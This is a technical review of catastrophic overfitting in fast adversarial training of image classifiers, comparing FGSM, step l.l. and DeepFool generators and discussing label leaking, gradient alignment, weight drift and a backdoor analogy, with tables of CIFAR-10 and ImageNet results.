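The main result of *Bilateral Adversarial Training* is 63.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step attack, compared with 47.2% for the 7-step network. That result comes from the full method, which also changes the training labels.

An ordinary label gives the true class a probability of 1. The method moves some of that probability to the wrong classes, giving the most to the least likely class and almost none to the most confusing one. On CIFAR-10, the true class keeps nine times the largest probability given to any wrong class. In the three-class example with class 1 true, the same rule changes the label from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.899, 0.001, 0.100). If all the wrong classes were equally likely, the result would be ordinary label smoothing.

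The next table shows the changes that lead from the plain one-step network to the headline result. Each row after the second keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD, ordinary labels | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Most confusing class with random start | 43.4% | – |
| Adding perturbed labels | 54.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubling the training time to 200 epochs | 57.5% | 55.2% |
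| Halving the training budget to 4 | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The plain one-step network was about 4 points less accurate than the 7-step network under the 20-step attack. The large gains came from perturbed labels, longer training and the smaller training budget. The labels also helped multi-step training. With them and 200 epochs at a training budget of 8, the 7-step network reached 57.5% under the 20-step attack, almost the same accuracy as the one-step network. The headline result is therefore not evidence that aiming at the most confusing class beats multi-step training.

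Croce and Hein later tested two of Wang and Zhang's networks with AutoAttack at the same budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from the reported 58.6% to 29.4% for one network and from 66.9% to 26.9% for the other. The second is almost certainly the headline network, which also scored 66.9% under the 20-step attack. Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' 7-step network kept 44.0% accuracy and Wong and colleagues' network, trained using FGSM with a random start, kept 43.2%, which reverses the order of the original comparison.

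The individual attacks show why the first tests missed this. With the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size left the network at 69.6% accuracy. The same kind of attack left it at 29.7% when it aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn and used a loss built from ratios of logit differences. Wang and Zhang had also used the Carlini–Wagner loss for 100 steps, but that left accuracy at 60.7%, which wasn't low enough to expose the problem.

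The result also counts against their reason for perturbing labels. They had found that adversarially trained networks have much smaller input gradients than ordinary ones, and proposed that small gradients contribute to robustness. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared length of their network's gradient was less than half that of a 7-step network. However, they warned that gradient size can't be used to rank adversarially trained networks by robustness, and the AutoAttack results support this.

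Croce and Hein tested only networks trained with perturbed labels, so the 26.9% should not be taken as evidence against the plain most-confusing-class step. With a random start and ordinary labels, training with that step did about as well against PGD as training with FGSM, and the two might well be close under AutoAttack too.

### Step l.l. under AutoAttack

Research on one-step training has since paid more attention to other parts of the training method. Teymourian and colleagues, for example, sort earlier remedies for catastrophic overfitting into groups that include random noise and adaptive step sizes. But in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained some CIFAR-10 networks on step l.l. examples and others on FGSM examples, and tested both with AutoAttack. Gomes wanted to find measures of gradient masking that take little compute, and used the networks as examples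 of different degrees of masking. All the tests in the table use a perturbation budget of 8/255, whatever the training budget.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 25-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l., 8/255 | 74.0% | 31.5% | 23.5% | 21.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM, 8/255, collapsed run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 7-step PGD, 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
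| Step l.l., 16/255 | 70.5% | 57.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 8/255, step l.l. gave higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than a successful FGSM run, the same pattern that Wang and Zhang found with random starts. The 5-point gap under AutoAttack is weak evidence by itself, because every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test on about 200 images and an uncertainty of about 6 points in each score. All three surviving networks also have low robustness. Even the one trained with 7-step PGD had only 27.5% robust accuracy, whereas Gomes measured 42.5% for the published network of Wong and colleagues.

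The evidence of collapse is much clearer. FGSM training at 8/255 was so unstable that Gomes included both a successful run and a collapsed one. At 16/255, networks trained with either generator had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, though the step l.l. network still scored 57.0% under FGSM. Replacing the true label with the least likely class therefore didn't prevent collapse at 16/255.

Neither Gomes nor Wang and Zhang trained on random targets or predicted labels, so their results do not show how step rnd. and FGSM-pred compare with FGSM under strong attacks.

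### Why the ImageNet recommendation was different

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers used different measures, and a generator can rank first by one and last by another. Kurakin and colleagues preferred target-class steps because the resulting networks did well on clean and one-step adversarial images without signs of label leaking. Vivek and colleagues looked at attack strength, and Wang and Zhang looked at accuracy under multi-step PGD.

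The random start probably explains more. Kurakin and colleagues didn't use one, and the rows without a random start in Wang and Zhang's ablation partly support Kurakin and colleagues' preference for step l.l. over FGSM. Neither network had any accuracy left under the 7-step attack, but the step l.l. network scored 92.6% on clean images and the FGSM network only 55.2%. On FGSM images transferred from an undefended network, the step l.l. network scored 80.9% and the FGSM network 56.2%. With a random start, FGSM training recovered its clean accuracy and overtook step l.l. under PGD. Step l.l. may therefore have been the better choice in 2016 because it avoided some of the damage that FGSM training did without a random start.

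The number of classes is a less convincing explanation. Step l.l. seems to have been harsher than FGSM on an undefended Inception v3 with a thousand classes, even though the least likely of that many classes should usually be very remote, which ought to make the attack weak. This may be because label smoothing weakened FGSM there. Vivek and colleagues found FGSM stronger whether there were ten classes or a hundred.

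The data set could still affect label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues' step l.l. network showed no sign of it on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 Wang and Zhang's step l.l. network without a random start scored 5 points higher under FGSM than on clean images. However, Wang and Zhang trained only on perturbed images at a single ε, whereas Kurakin and colleagues mixed in clean images and varied ε, and either difference could have contributed.

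Wang and Zhang found ImageNet difficult enough that they used two steps instead of one, so their experiment on it doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Their evidence for the one-step version comes from smaller images.

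## Measurements of the loss surface after one-step training

At a budget of 16/255, the networks that Gomes trained lost almost all their robustness whether the generator used the true label or the least likely class. Tramèr and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that the main weakness is the linear approximation, which every one-step generator uses regardless of the label and which training can make less accurate.

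### The degenerate minimum

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the two ways of lowering the one-step loss, resisting perturbations and weakening the generator, are separate global minima of the training problem if the network is flexible enough. Write x_adv for the generator's perturbed image. At the robust minimum,

$$L(x_{\text{adv}},y)\approx\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\approx 0$$

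At the other, which they call degenerate, the one-step loss is far below the maximum:

$$L(x_{\text{adv}},y)\ll\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)$$

They compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

A network can have a steep gradient and a harmless one-step perturbation only if its loss surface curves strongly. Let s be the slope of the loss at the clean image, measured along the generator's step. For a sign step, s is the L1 norm of the gradient. If the loss is smooth and returns to its starting value after the full step of size ε, then by Taylor's theorem its second derivative along the step must equal −2s/ε at some point on the way. A steeper gradient therefore requires more curvature. Teymourian and colleagues similarly argue that if the loss starts to fall beyond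 a certain step length, there must be high curvature along the gradient.

### Measurements on the step l.l. network

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with step l.l., which never uses the true label. On 1,000 random test images, they compared the loss after one step with the loss after a multi-step attack, which they used as a proxy for the unknown maximum loss.

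| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained with step l.l. |
|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of the multi-step loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The figures in the first row must be shares of the optimum loss, so higher is better. The paper ambiguously describes step l.l. as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, which would normally mean reaching at least 81% of it. On that reading, the drop to 7% would be an improvement, but Tramèr and colleagues present it as a deterioration. Elsewhere they write that a similar ratio "improves" from 8% to 14%. A second network, Inception ResNet v2, gave almost the same result, with 17% after ordinary training and 8% after step l.l. training.

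These shares are upper limits because the multi-step attack may miss the true maximum. If the attack fell further short of that maximum on the adversarially trained network, the real drop was larger than reported.

The cosines are low for both networks. If both perturbations changed every pixel value by the full ε, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that they moved 56.5% of the values in the same direction. At 0.02 the share would be 51%, barely more than chance. Step l.l. was a crude approximation even for the ordinary network, where Tramèr and colleagues considered it a good training attack.

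The gradient norm helps to rule out the more favourable explanation that one-step perturbations did little damage because the loss surface had become flat around the images. A surface that stayed flat across the budget would make the network robust, but its gradients would be short, and here the average norm rose by 70%. A longer gradient normally means a larger rise in the loss for a step of the same size. The one-step attack nevertheless achieved a smaller share of the loss that the multi-step attack reached nearby, so the surface was steep at the image and then curved away from that initial slope. A few images with very long gradients could have raised the average, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a surface that had become flat everywhere.

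To count harmful directions, Tramèr and colleagues also built up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations for each of 500 correctly classified images, all aligned with the gradient as closely as possible. For about 80% of the images, none of these perturbations fooled the step l.l. network at ε = 10 and 16. For most of the remaining images, at least 90 did. A robust network could produce the 80% figure too, but this network's accuracy had fallen to 1.5% under the iterative least-likely attack at ε = 16. Nearly all of the images in that 80% must therefore have had a harmful perturbation in some direction other than the gradient's.

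These comparisons are all between finished networks, but a training experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the cause. Tramèr and colleagues alternated between step l.l. perturbations made on the network in training and ones made on fixed networks trained beforehand. The network in training couldn't weaken the perturbations made on the fixed networks. The one-step share rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and to 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. The rule for choosing the target class was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the source of the gradient matters and that step l.l. doesn't protect the gradient. The new networks also trained for longer and with smaller batches, which may have contributed to the rise.

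### Gradient alignment before and after collapse

These measurements need a multi-step attack for comparison. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a measure of local linearity that doesn't, which they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

η is random noise drawn uniformly from the whole L∞ budget. The measure compares the gradient's direction at the clean image with its direction at a random nearby point, and averages over images.

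If the gradient points the same way everywhere in the budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the exact maximum. This holds even if the gradient's length varies, because moving a pixel further in the FGSM direction never lowers the loss. An alignment near 0 means the gradient at the clean image is almost perpendicular to the gradients around it.

In the CIFAR-10 run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment started at 0.85 with random weights and was 0.95 just before the collapse. Within one epoch it fell to 0.05, and the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was a nearly optimal generator for most of the run and then stopped working almost at once.

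*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) reports another sign of the same change. In a similar run, the perturbations from a multi-step attack became smaller as the network collapsed. This happened even with a 2-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time. A plausible reason is that successive gradients no longer pointed in similar directions, so the steps partly cancelled out.

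To see how alignment can disappear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single layer of four filters, small patterns that it compares with every patch of the image. This network also collapsed, and one of its filters had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify pixel noise. The filter's output was negative for most patches of a clean image, and the network sets negative outputs to zero, so those patches contributed nothing to the gradient. Adding a little noise made the output positive for nearly half of those patches.

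Suppose such a filter covers 1,000 equally weighted patches. It is on for 10 of them in the clean image, for 500 after noise is added, and for 5 in both cases. The alignment is then 5/√(10 × 500), or about 0.07. In the real network, setting that one filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, which shows that the filter had destroyed the local linearity in this tiny network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

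They also changed the training loss to penalise low alignment, a method they call GradAlign. With it, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse even at a budget of 32/255 or when extended to 200 epochs, but it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training. If keeping alignment high prevents collapse, then collapse probably requires alignment to fall. The experiment doesn't show why alignment falls without the penalty.

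In their ImageNet runs at 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually under FGSM training and the network never collapsed. At 6/255, the network trained with a random start lost both alignment and PGD accuracy after three epochs, while the one trained with plain FGSM didn't. This is the reverse of what usually happened on CIFAR-10, but they didn't repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain it.

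### One-step DeepFool

FGSM always takes a step of the same length. If collapse depended on that, a generator with an adjustable step length should avoid it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested such a generator, a single iteration of the older DeepFool attack.

DeepFool treats the logits as linear and looks for the nearest decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes. Let h be the logit of a rival class minus the logit of the predicted class, so h is negative at the clean image. An L∞ step of size t can raise h by at most t times the L1 norm of its gradient. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a step of size |h|/‖∇h‖₁. DeepFool computes this for every rival class, picks the smallest, and goes slightly too far to make sure of crossing. With the 2% overshoot that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used, the perturbation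 is

$$\delta=1.02\,\frac{|h|}{\|\nabla_x h\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x h)$$

If the gap between the logits is 3 and the L1 norm is 150, each pixel moves by 0.0204, or about 5.2/255. An image closer to a boundary gets a smaller perturbation. The method linearises the network once, as FGSM does, but comparing the rival classes requires a gradient for each logit.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, FGSM training collapsed at epoch 13, almost within a single epoch. DeepFool training collapsed more slowly, with accuracy under PGD starting to fall around epoch 36 and reaching zero around epoch 65. At 6/255, DeepFool training didn't collapse. The collapse at 8/255 shows that catastrophic overfitting doesn't require FGSM, a fixed step length or the cross-entropy loss. Both generators use the sign of a gradient, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sign matters.

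The two collapsed networks had different loss surfaces. In the FGSM network, a new decision boundary had appeared along the FGSM direction. Accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose again beyond that, so the full step went past the most harmful region. The DeepFool network had no new boundary along the step, and longer perturbations still reduced accuracy more than shorter ones, but the generator's own perturbations had shrunk until they were too small to be effective.

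The formula suggests that one failure of the linear approximation could produce both of these very different results, though this is an inference. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the gradient norm jumped in both networks, although it ended up almost ten times as high with FGSM. A larger gradient increases the denominator and so shortens the DeepFool step. If the surface then curves, that step stops before the real boundary, whereas the FGSM step keeps its full length and overshoots.

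Overshooting doesn't seem to start the FGSM collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed training from just before the collapse and measured the network batch by batch. Between batches 140 and 392, PGD accuracy fell to zero, while accuracy along the FGSM direction rose to about the same level at 20%, 60% and 100% of the full step length, so the direction had stopped working at any length. Short steps became more harmful than long ones only after batch 392, as the gradient norm grew quickly. The rise and fall in loss along the step that Teymourian and colleagues emphasise may therefore be a late stage of the collapse.

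### Collapse as weight drift

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) described the collapse as a movement of the weights. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved both the current weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Each update moves the average 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates.

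The network collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs with different seeds. In the run that Pan tracked most closely, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation fell from 0.82 to 0.00. With averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% over the same period, and the cosine stayed at or above 0.75.

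Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, for 12 pairs saved around the collapse, and recomputed the FGSM perturbations at each point:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every path, and it was no lower at the collapsed end than at the start. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Pan concludes that the weights drift along directions that hardly affect the training loss, so training does not bring them back.

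The path may be much less flat than the 7.5% suggests when the change is compared with how far training can still reduce the loss. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, so under the usual convention even a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.44, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.30. If the loss was 1.8, a 7.5% change would be 0.135, more than a third of the distance to the lowest possible value.

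The weight-drift account mostly completes the curvature account. The fall in the cosine is the same failure of linearisation measured in the earlier papers, and the degenerate minimum already implies that one-step loss can stay low while robustness disappears. Pan adds a finer timeline and describes how the network moves from the robust state to the non-robust one. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, a change that measurements once per epoch would miss. The accounts differ on why the weights move. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the network learns to produce weak perturbations because this lowers its loss, whereas Pan attributes the movement to unopposed noise.

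Pan's remedy, which resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, provides a partial test. Pan applied it to a different one-step method, which also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.45%.

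That comparison overstates the remedy's effect, because only one of the four runs triggered a reset. One seed collapsed without the remedy but survived with it, even though no reset took place. A closer comparison used two runs that were identical up to epoch 18. One had an 8-point threshold, reset in time, and finished at 50.6%. The other had a 10-point threshold, reset one epoch later, and finished at 7.9%. This is good evidence that the averaged weights were still in a robust region and that returning to them rescued the run.

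On plain FGSM training, the resets gave only 38.3%, about what the averaged weights achieve without them. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which pushes the weights in a consistent direction and eventually shifts their average too. But the paired checkpoints and the straight-line paths also came from plain FGSM training, so random noise can't fully explain the drift Pan measured there.

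Other work on the weights also suggests that training steadily pushes them toward collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned collapsed networks on clean images. This relieved the collapse for a while, but it tended to come back. Penalising weights that were far from their layer's average kept training stable. They attribute the collapse to patterns in the perturbations that act as label signals. Pan explains it differently, but both locate the change in the weights.

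The change is harder to find in a deep network than in the four-filter one. Pan took the groups of weights that accounted for the top 20% of the change and restored them to their values before the collapse. Validation accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage seems to be spread widely.

### What makes the surface curve

Measurements on a trained network can show that its gradient points attacks in the wrong direction, and they can rule out explanations that predict a different loss surface. They can't establish a cause alone, because robustness, curvature and gradient norm all change within a few hundred batches. Any of these changes could cause the others, or something else could cause all three. Knowing which came first narrows the possibilities, but an early change may still be only an effect of something else.

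*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by gradient norm and trained a separate network on each group. As the step size increased, the networks trained on the large-norm groups collapsed first. This makes it less likely that large gradients are only a consequence of collapse. But images with large gradients may differ in other ways, such as being harder to classify, so the norm itself may not cause the collapse.

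Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argue that finding the cause requires making collapse happen where it otherwise wouldn't. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, the same for all images in a class, and trained with FGSM at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which the original images don't cause collapse. The network collapsed when the pattern was about as strong as the budget. Much weaker patterns made no difference, and much stronger ones let the network classify robustly from the pattern alone.

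Curvature was measured as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the image, averaged over 100 training images. Before the collapse, it rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training. It soon levelled off with PGD but kept growing with FGSM, ending about 100 times as high. One-step training therefore doesn't cause the early rise, but a one-step generator cannot contain it because its linear approximation ignores curvature.

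A control experiment by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues supports their explanation of the rise in curvature. They removed the part of each image that overlapped mathematically with the added patterns, so that the network could use either the pattern or the image without combining them. None of the networks trained on these images collapsed, and curvature stayed low. They conclude that the surface curves because the network has to combine easy features with harder, more robust ones. Once the curvature makes FGSM ineffective, the network can return to using the easy features alone. In the original experiment it did, and its accuracy on images without the patterns dropped.

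This is the strongest causal evidence of the group, but it concerns patterns that the researchers added to the data themselves. They also found that, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with added patterns, PGD failed to find harmful perturbations after the collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that the network wasn't robust. A small gap between one-step and PGD losses therefore doesn't guarantee a well-behaved surface.

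Their best evidence for natural images comes from filtering the finest detail out of CIFAR-10. With the filter, FGSM training at 8/255 reached 47.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.0% on the original images, and PGD training reached 49.7%. At 16/255, FGSM training still collapsed to 0.0% with the filter, so fine detail can't be the only kind of feature involved.

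## Tests of whether the perturbation gives away the label

The FGSM-trained network in which Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, and many networks since have done the same. A loss surface that curves back can explain why one-step perturbations become harmless, but it is less obvious why they would improve accuracy.

One explanation is that the network learns to recognise the label from the perturbation (label reading). The other is that the loss surface bends, so the loss rises at the start of the step but falls below its starting value by the end. Distinguishing the two requires perturbations computed for a label that differs from the image's class.

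### Leaking after training without true labels

Na and colleagues trained 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with step l.l. and much the same procedure as the 2016 ImageNet study, so the perturbations were made without the true labels. The second network in the table was also penalised for representing a clean image and its perturbed copy differently. The third was also trained on one-step perturbations made on fixed networks, as Tramèr and colleagues had proposed.

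| Training | Clean | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 16 | Step l.l., ε = 16 | Multi-step FGSM, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | 92.3% | 86.0% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 9.2% |
| Step l.l. with similarity penalty | 92.3% | 81.6% | 91.6% | 89.4% | 20.9% |
| Step l.l. with fixed networks | 92.3% | 84.1% | 72.9% | 74.3% | 21.1% |

The first network scored 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16, nearly 3 points more than on clean ones. Na and colleagues concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training and doesn't require true labels.

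To explain it, they compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its perturbed copy, for 128 test images and a range of ε. The correlation between the two fell faster along the FGSM and step l.l. directions than along random signs. Adversarial training made it fall at smaller ε. For FGSM, it turned slightly negative when ε was between about 1 and 3. A negative correlation suggests that going further in the original direction lowers the loss, which would fit the dip in accuracy at ε = 2 and the recovery by ε = 16. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) later called training examples "abnormal" if their loss falls after a step meant to raise it.

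The correlations only partly support the bent-surface explanation. They are averages, and the correlation with the clean gradient isn't quite the slope along a sign step, which depends on the signs of the clean gradient, not its magnitudes. The larger problem is that a fall from the peak may only return the loss to its starting value. FGSM corrected the network's predictions on at least 2.9% of all test images, or 38% of its errors on clean images, and these corrections required the loss on the true label to end well below its starting value.

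Na and colleagues also asked why training on step l.l. affects FGSM accuracy. For each photograph, they compared the gradient at the step l.l. image with the gradient at the FGSM image. The two gradients stayed highly correlated even at large ε, in networks with and without adversarial training. The loss surface is therefore similar around both perturbed images, and they take this to be why training on one generator protects against the other.

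Given their logit weights, FGSM and step l.l. both push down the logit of the true class when the network is confident and correct, as it usually is on training images late in training. A network trained only on step l.l. could therefore learn that the class being pushed down is the right answer, though this is an inference.

This would explain why the same network scored only 90.7% on step l.l. images, lower than on clean images. When the network misclassifies an image, FGSM still pushes down the true class, but step l.l. mostly pushes down the wrongly predicted class. Answering with the pushed-down class would therefore correct the mistake on FGSM images but repeat it on step l.l. images.

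Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the perturbation was made with the true label, but misclassifies it when the perturbation was made without it. At least 4.5% of Na and colleagues' test images meet that definition, since this is the gap between the FGSM and step l.l. scores. So the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Labels can leak even if the perturbations used in training were made without true labels, but the leak was found using test perturbations that were made with them.

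### Perturbations made with random labels

Misclassified images are a natural test of whether the network reads the label from the perturbation, because FGSM then uses the true label, which the network didn't predict. This test is easy, since the true class often ranks a close second. He, Li and colleagues (2023) made it much harder in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* by drawing the label at random.

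They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and no weight decay, which makes collapse easier to reproduce. It collapsed at epoch 23 with a budget of 8/255 and at epoch 10 with 16/255. For each image x they then drew a random label r and computed

$$x_r=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,r)\big)$$

A prediction of r counted as correct, whatever the image showed. The step is designed to make r less likely, so a high score is hard to get by accident.

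| Network | Accuracy on FGSM images made with the true label | Agreement with a random label |
|---|---|---|
| Robust to the perturbation | At most about the clean accuracy | About 10% or less |
| Unaffected, because the perturbation does nothing | Equal to the clean accuracy | About 10% |
| Reads the label from the perturbation | Can exceed the clean accuracy | Well above 10% |

If a network is robust, or if the perturbations have no effect on it, it still predicts from the image, and a random label matches that prediction one time in ten. An ordinary FGSM test computes the perturbation from the true label, so it can't show whether a correct answer came from the image or from the perturbation.

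After collapse, the agreement rose gradually to about 40% for the network trained at 8/255 and to more than 90% for the one trained at 16/255. These scores are for training images, but He and colleagues saw similar results on test images. The scores also include the tenth of images whose random label happened to be the true one. Even if the network got all of those right, it also predicted the random label for at least a third of the images where that label was wrong at 8/255, and for at least 89% of them at 16/255.

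This is strong evidence of label reading, because the network would still predict the true class if the loss surface had only flattened out or returned the loss to its starting value.

He and colleagues also perturbed one test image with steps of increasing length, repeating this ten times with a different class as the label each time. Short steps made the network misclassify the image. When the step was close to full length, the network gave a high probability to whichever class they had used to compute the gradient. One image is weak evidence, but they saw the same pattern in a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10. The pattern also matches Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that collapsed networks do worst at about 20% of the full step.

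At 8/255, the label used to make the perturbation seems to influence the network's prediction without fully determining it. One collapsed ResNet-18 classified 75.9% of clean images and 99.3% of FGSM images correctly, so perturbations made with the true label corrected at least 97% of its errors. When the perturbation was made with a random label, which usually disagrees with the image, the network predicted that label far less often. The network probably combines evidence from the perturbation and the image, and a larger budget increases the perturbation's influence.

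These results are hard to reconcile with Pan's description of the training attack after collapse as a no-op, because a no-op would leave agreement with random labels at 10%. The accuracies in Pan's run are consistent with that description. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and accuracy under a weak 3-step attack rose to 86%, as one would expect if the perturbations had stopped working.

Timing may account for the difference. Pan's close-up measurements end within about two epochs of the collapse, whereas the agreement He and colleagues measured kept rising with further training. The perturbations may first become useless and only later informative. The two training recipes also differ, so a random-label test on Pan's checkpoints would be more convincing than a comparison across papers.

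### Removing one channel

If a network recognises labels in perturbations, some part of it must be responsible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found a single responsible filter in a tiny network. He et al. looked for something similar in the ResNet-18's first layer, which has 64 channels, each the output of one learned filter. They measured how much each channel varied over the perturbed training images. After collapse, a few channels varied much more than before, and many hardly varied at all.

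They then removed the channel with the highest variance and measured accuracy again. FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Removing the top channel from the same kind of network before collapse lowered its FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points, from 50.0%. So the collapsed network relied on one channel to classify FGSM images correctly but hardly needed it for clean ones.

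The result is less clear in the WideResNet-28-10, whose first layer has only 16 channels. After collapse, removing a channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points, from 99.5%, and clean accuracy by 10.4 points. In a WideResNet that had not collapsed, removing a channel lowered accuracy by about 20 points on both clean and FGSM images. These networks therefore depend heavily on single channels even without collapse, but the drops on clean and FGSM images differ greatly only after it.

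Removing a channel also changes the gradient. Remeasuring FGSM accuracy normally means computing new perturbations on the altered network, and without the dominant channel these may point in a more harmful direction. The fall to 13.0% could therefore mean that the network could no longer use the perturbation to identify the label, that FGSM became an effective attack again, or both. Testing the altered network on the old perturbations would separate these explanations. If accuracy on them fell to roughly the clean accuracy, the channel had been supplying the label.

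Removing the channel left the network's accuracy under PGD close to zero. Robustness returned after a short period of further training, but later disappeared again. This helps reconcile the channel result with Pan's finding that restoring the most-changed fifth of the weights recovered little robustness. One channel may be enough to recognise FGSM perturbations even if the damage to robustness is spread over many weights.

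### Collapse as a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of its training images. The trained network then predicts a chosen class whenever an image contains the trigger. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues proposed that catastrophic overfitting works the same way, except that the network learns to respond to a trigger that FGSM produces from the network's own gradients, not one planted by an attacker.

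The proposal builds on *Catastrophic Overfitting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared the network's internal activations on clean and perturbed images and suggested that a collapsed network handles the two along separate pathways. The 2026 paper tests this by comparing the sign perturbations of different classes. In a CIFAR-10 network trained at 16/255, the perturbations formed distinct groups by class at epoch 5, when training was still stable. At epoch 20, after the collapse, the groups overlapped completely, with a measured distance of zero. Zhao and colleagues infer that a separate pathway dominates the gradient after the collapse.

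This is odd evidence for a trigger, because a trigger for a class should make its perturbations easier to tell apart from those of other classes. Overlapping groups fit the no-op view at least as well. Zhao and colleagues reply that class triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation, which the overall distance could miss. Alternatively, the network may determine the label from the perturbation and the image together, in which case perturbations needn't form groups.

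Their more direct test looks for a pattern shared by all the perturbations of one class. They keep a running average m_t of the sign perturbations s for class t and add a term to the training loss:

$$m_t\leftarrow 0.9\,m_t+0.1\,\mathbb{E}[s\mid y=t],\qquad L_{\text{aux}}=-\alpha\,\|s-m_t\|_2$$

Lowering this term makes each perturbation less like the average perturbation for its class. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM and a random start. It also includes two remedies from research on backdoors. All scores are from the end of training, at a budget of 16/255.

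| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adding the class-pattern term | 73.3% | 44.2% | 34.0% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images after collapse | 73.8% | 44.5% | 34.4% | 15.1% |
| Penalising outlying weights | 74.8% | 46.8% | 36.2% | 15.7% |

The class-pattern term prevented collapse here, on CIFAR-100 and with a second architecture. This doesn't confirm that class triggers exist, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does. As printed, the term shouldn't affect the weights, because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Their code presumably uses a smoother substitute, and a term that acts on input gradients could stabilise training for reasons unrelated to classes. They needed a control that pushes perturbations away from the average of a randomly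 chosen group of images. If that worked equally well, class patterns would have little to do with the effect.

The fine-tuning remedy was to train the collapsed network for one epoch on clean images. Updating all the weights gave three stable runs out of three, while updating only the first layers gave none.

The more lasting remedy came from the observation that collapsed networks have some weights far from their layer's average. For each weight w in a convolutional layer, with mean absolute weight w̄, the penalty is approximately

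$$|w-\bar w|\,\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w}-10\right)$$

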